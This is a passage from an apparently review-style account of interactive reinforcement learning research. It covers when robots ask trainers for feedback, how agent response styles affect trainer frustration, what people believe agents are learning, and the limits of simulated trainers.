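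Afterwards, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues let each robot continue learning in simulation, without any feedback. The way the robot had asked for attention did not significantly affect how well it then learned. They attribute this to the short rounds, which all began from the same partly trained robot. In a longer simulation with a simulated trainer, asking only when unsure brought 11 per cent more reward during training than asking at fixed intervals, with 90 per cent less feedback.

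Under this method, feedback would fall even if the trainer never tired, because the robot asks less often as more states have an approved action. In one training run, it stopped asking after 73 actions.

### Waiting for the agent to respond

Trainers in several experiments were asked how frustrated they were. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) presents an agent designed to be less frustrating to teach. If the trainer says "right", the agent moves right at once and keeps moving right for a set number of steps, like an object that coasts after a push. It also stores the advice for the squares it passes through and follows it again when it returns to them, unless the trainer says something different.

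Twenty-four people with no expertise in machine learning trained this agent and one that used the Advise rule. Each agent had to find an injured person in a small game world and take them to the exit while avoiding radiation. People gave the first agent spoken directions and the second spoken praise or criticism. They could stop whenever they were satisfied or had had enough. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated the agent that took directions as significantly less frustrating, quicker to respond and more intelligent. On average, it also took less time to train, needed fewer steps and earned more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input.

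The two agents differed in both what trainers could tell them and how quickly they responded, so this comparison can't show that waiting caused people's annoyance. Feigh and Krening (2018) report in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* that one participant complained of feeling "powerless to direct future actions" of the agent that took only praise and criticism.

Feigh and Krening also describe an experiment that changed one feature of the interaction at a time. Another 24 people trained four agents that used the same kind of Q-learning and took spoken directions. One agent followed each direction for one step and another for five. A third waited two seconds before following a direction, and a fourth ignored some directions at random. People usually spent about four minutes on each agent. They found the agent with the two-second delay the most frustrating and rated it worst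 for responsiveness, clarity and intelligence. The five-step agent was the least frustrating. It earned more reward in less time, and with less advice, than either the delayed agent or the one that ignored some directions.

Feigh and Krening conclude that people do worse with the agent they like least, but the experiment doesn't show that frustrated people became worse trainers. The delay may have lowered the reward directly, for instance if a direction meant for one square took effect on another.

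In the Minecraft mazes, Srivastava and colleagues compared the same four response styles, with arrow keys instead of speech. The trainer could see only part of the maze at a time. The unreliable agent followed advice 60 per cent of the time, and the delayed agent stood still for two seconds before obeying. Response style had a strong effect on frustration in the maze without water (F = 27.6, p < 0.001) and a weaker one in the maze with water (F = 9.3, p < 0.001). A rough calculation from these values and the number of participants suggests that response style accounted for nearly half of the variation in frustration ratings in the first experiment and about a fifth in the second.

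In these mazes, trainers no longer minded the delay and rated the delayed agent about as well as the two that obeyed at once. With water in the maze, the delayed agent was the least frustrating. The pause gave trainers time to think when a wrong step could end the attempt and the way ahead was partly hidden. The agent that sometimes ignored its trainer was the most frustrating in both mazes.

People also mentioned obedience more often than speed when they explained what had made an agent frustrating to teach. The table shows how many mentioned each feature.

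| Feature | Maze without water | Maze with water |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent followed advice | 67% | 50% |
| How quickly it responded | 33% | 47% |
| Whether it behaved randomly | 33% | 27% |
| Whether people could understand what it was doing | 33% | 23% |
| How much instruction it needed | 29% | 13% |

Less frustrating agents did not always perform better. In the maze with water, the delayed agent was the least frustrating, but it took much longer to train than in the maze without water and did worse than the agent that obeyed each instruction for one step. The unreliable agent was the most frustrating and needed more steps to finish, but an agent that ignores two-fifths of its advice would probably need more steps even with a calm trainer. People also did not give up on it, and it was the only agent they advised as much late in the session as early on. Frustration clearly changed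 the ratings, but none of these results shows that it changed how well people trained.

None of these experiments measured how impatient the trainers were or made some more impatient than others. The two-second delay comes closest because it changes how long a trainer waits, but waiting two seconds for an agent to obey is different from waiting an hour for it to learn. Srivastava and colleagues told people they could stop if they were too frustrated to continue. This could have shown when people lose patience with slow learning, but they did not report how many stopped for that reason.

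### What people think the agent is doing

A trainer's patience probably depends on how fast they think the agent is learning. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning without a trainer. One had to clean a floor without breaking any vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. For each robot, people watched clips from the beginning, middle and end of its training, and estimated what percentage of the task it had learned.

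Their estimates followed the robots' real progress. They thought the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the pushing robot later, which matched the robots' rewards. But the videos made progress unusually easy to see. The cleaning robot's video covered 10,000 attempts in 94 seconds by showing only every 500th attempt. Someone training a robot live sees every failure in between, and might watch for a long time without noticing any change.

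People were less accurate about what the robots were trying to do. Some thought the pushing robot was trying to place the box safely for the patient, but its reward depended only on how close the box was to the target and whether it arrived. In earlier interviews with nine people, some similarly believed that an agent crossing a frozen lake was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible. A trainer who believes a robot is already trying to be careful may see no need to scold it for taking risks.

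They also had mixed ideas about how the robots learned. Many mentioned trial and error or reward and punishment, which is roughly right. Others credited the robots with reasoning, such as dividing the room into quarters and searching them in turn. Only eight of the 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning, although everyone had just read an introduction to the subject.

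Such beliefs could make ordinary learning look like stubbornness. Suppose a Q-learning robot values a bad action at 10 and a good one at 5, and each scolding moves its estimate for the bad action towards 0. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls to 9 after one scolding and is still above 5 after six, so the robot keeps choosing the bad action. A trainer who thinks the robot understood the first scolding may decide it is ignoring them. Hilpert and colleagues did not let people teach the robots, so their experiment can't show whether trainers react this way.

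### Simulated and real trainers

Much of the evidence on trainers' mistakes comes from programs that simulate trainers, as in the tests of CANDERE-COACH and the simulated errors in B-Pref. These programs are cheaper than hiring people, behave the same way every time and let researchers change one fault while keeping everything else fixed. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of people as unbiased and noisily rational are too simple for designing and testing algorithms.

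A simulated trainer can mislead researchers about which design is better. Krening tested her agent with a program that gave correct advice on a random 20 per cent of steps. When the agent followed each piece of advice for five steps instead of one, it did better at first but worse later. It applied earlier advice on squares next to walls, where it kept walking into the wall, and the program rarely corrected it. A person who saw this would quickly have told it to turn.

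The same agent did very well with a few well-chosen instructions. When the program gave only "down" and then "right", with each instruction lasting five steps, the agent finished in ten steps on every attempt and scored 102. This route passed next to the radiation. With four instructions, the agent went round the danger in 12 steps and scored 100, so a trainer could choose the safer route and lose two points. A researcher who had seen only the tests with random advice might have rejected the longer-lasting instructions.

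The simulation was otherwise a good guide. It correctly predicted that the agent would learn faster from people's directions than the Advise agent would from their praise and criticism. Krening doubts that more elaborate simulated trainers would remove the need for tests with people. People respond differently to the same algorithm, and a program that can give a certain kind of advice doesn't show that a person could or would give it.
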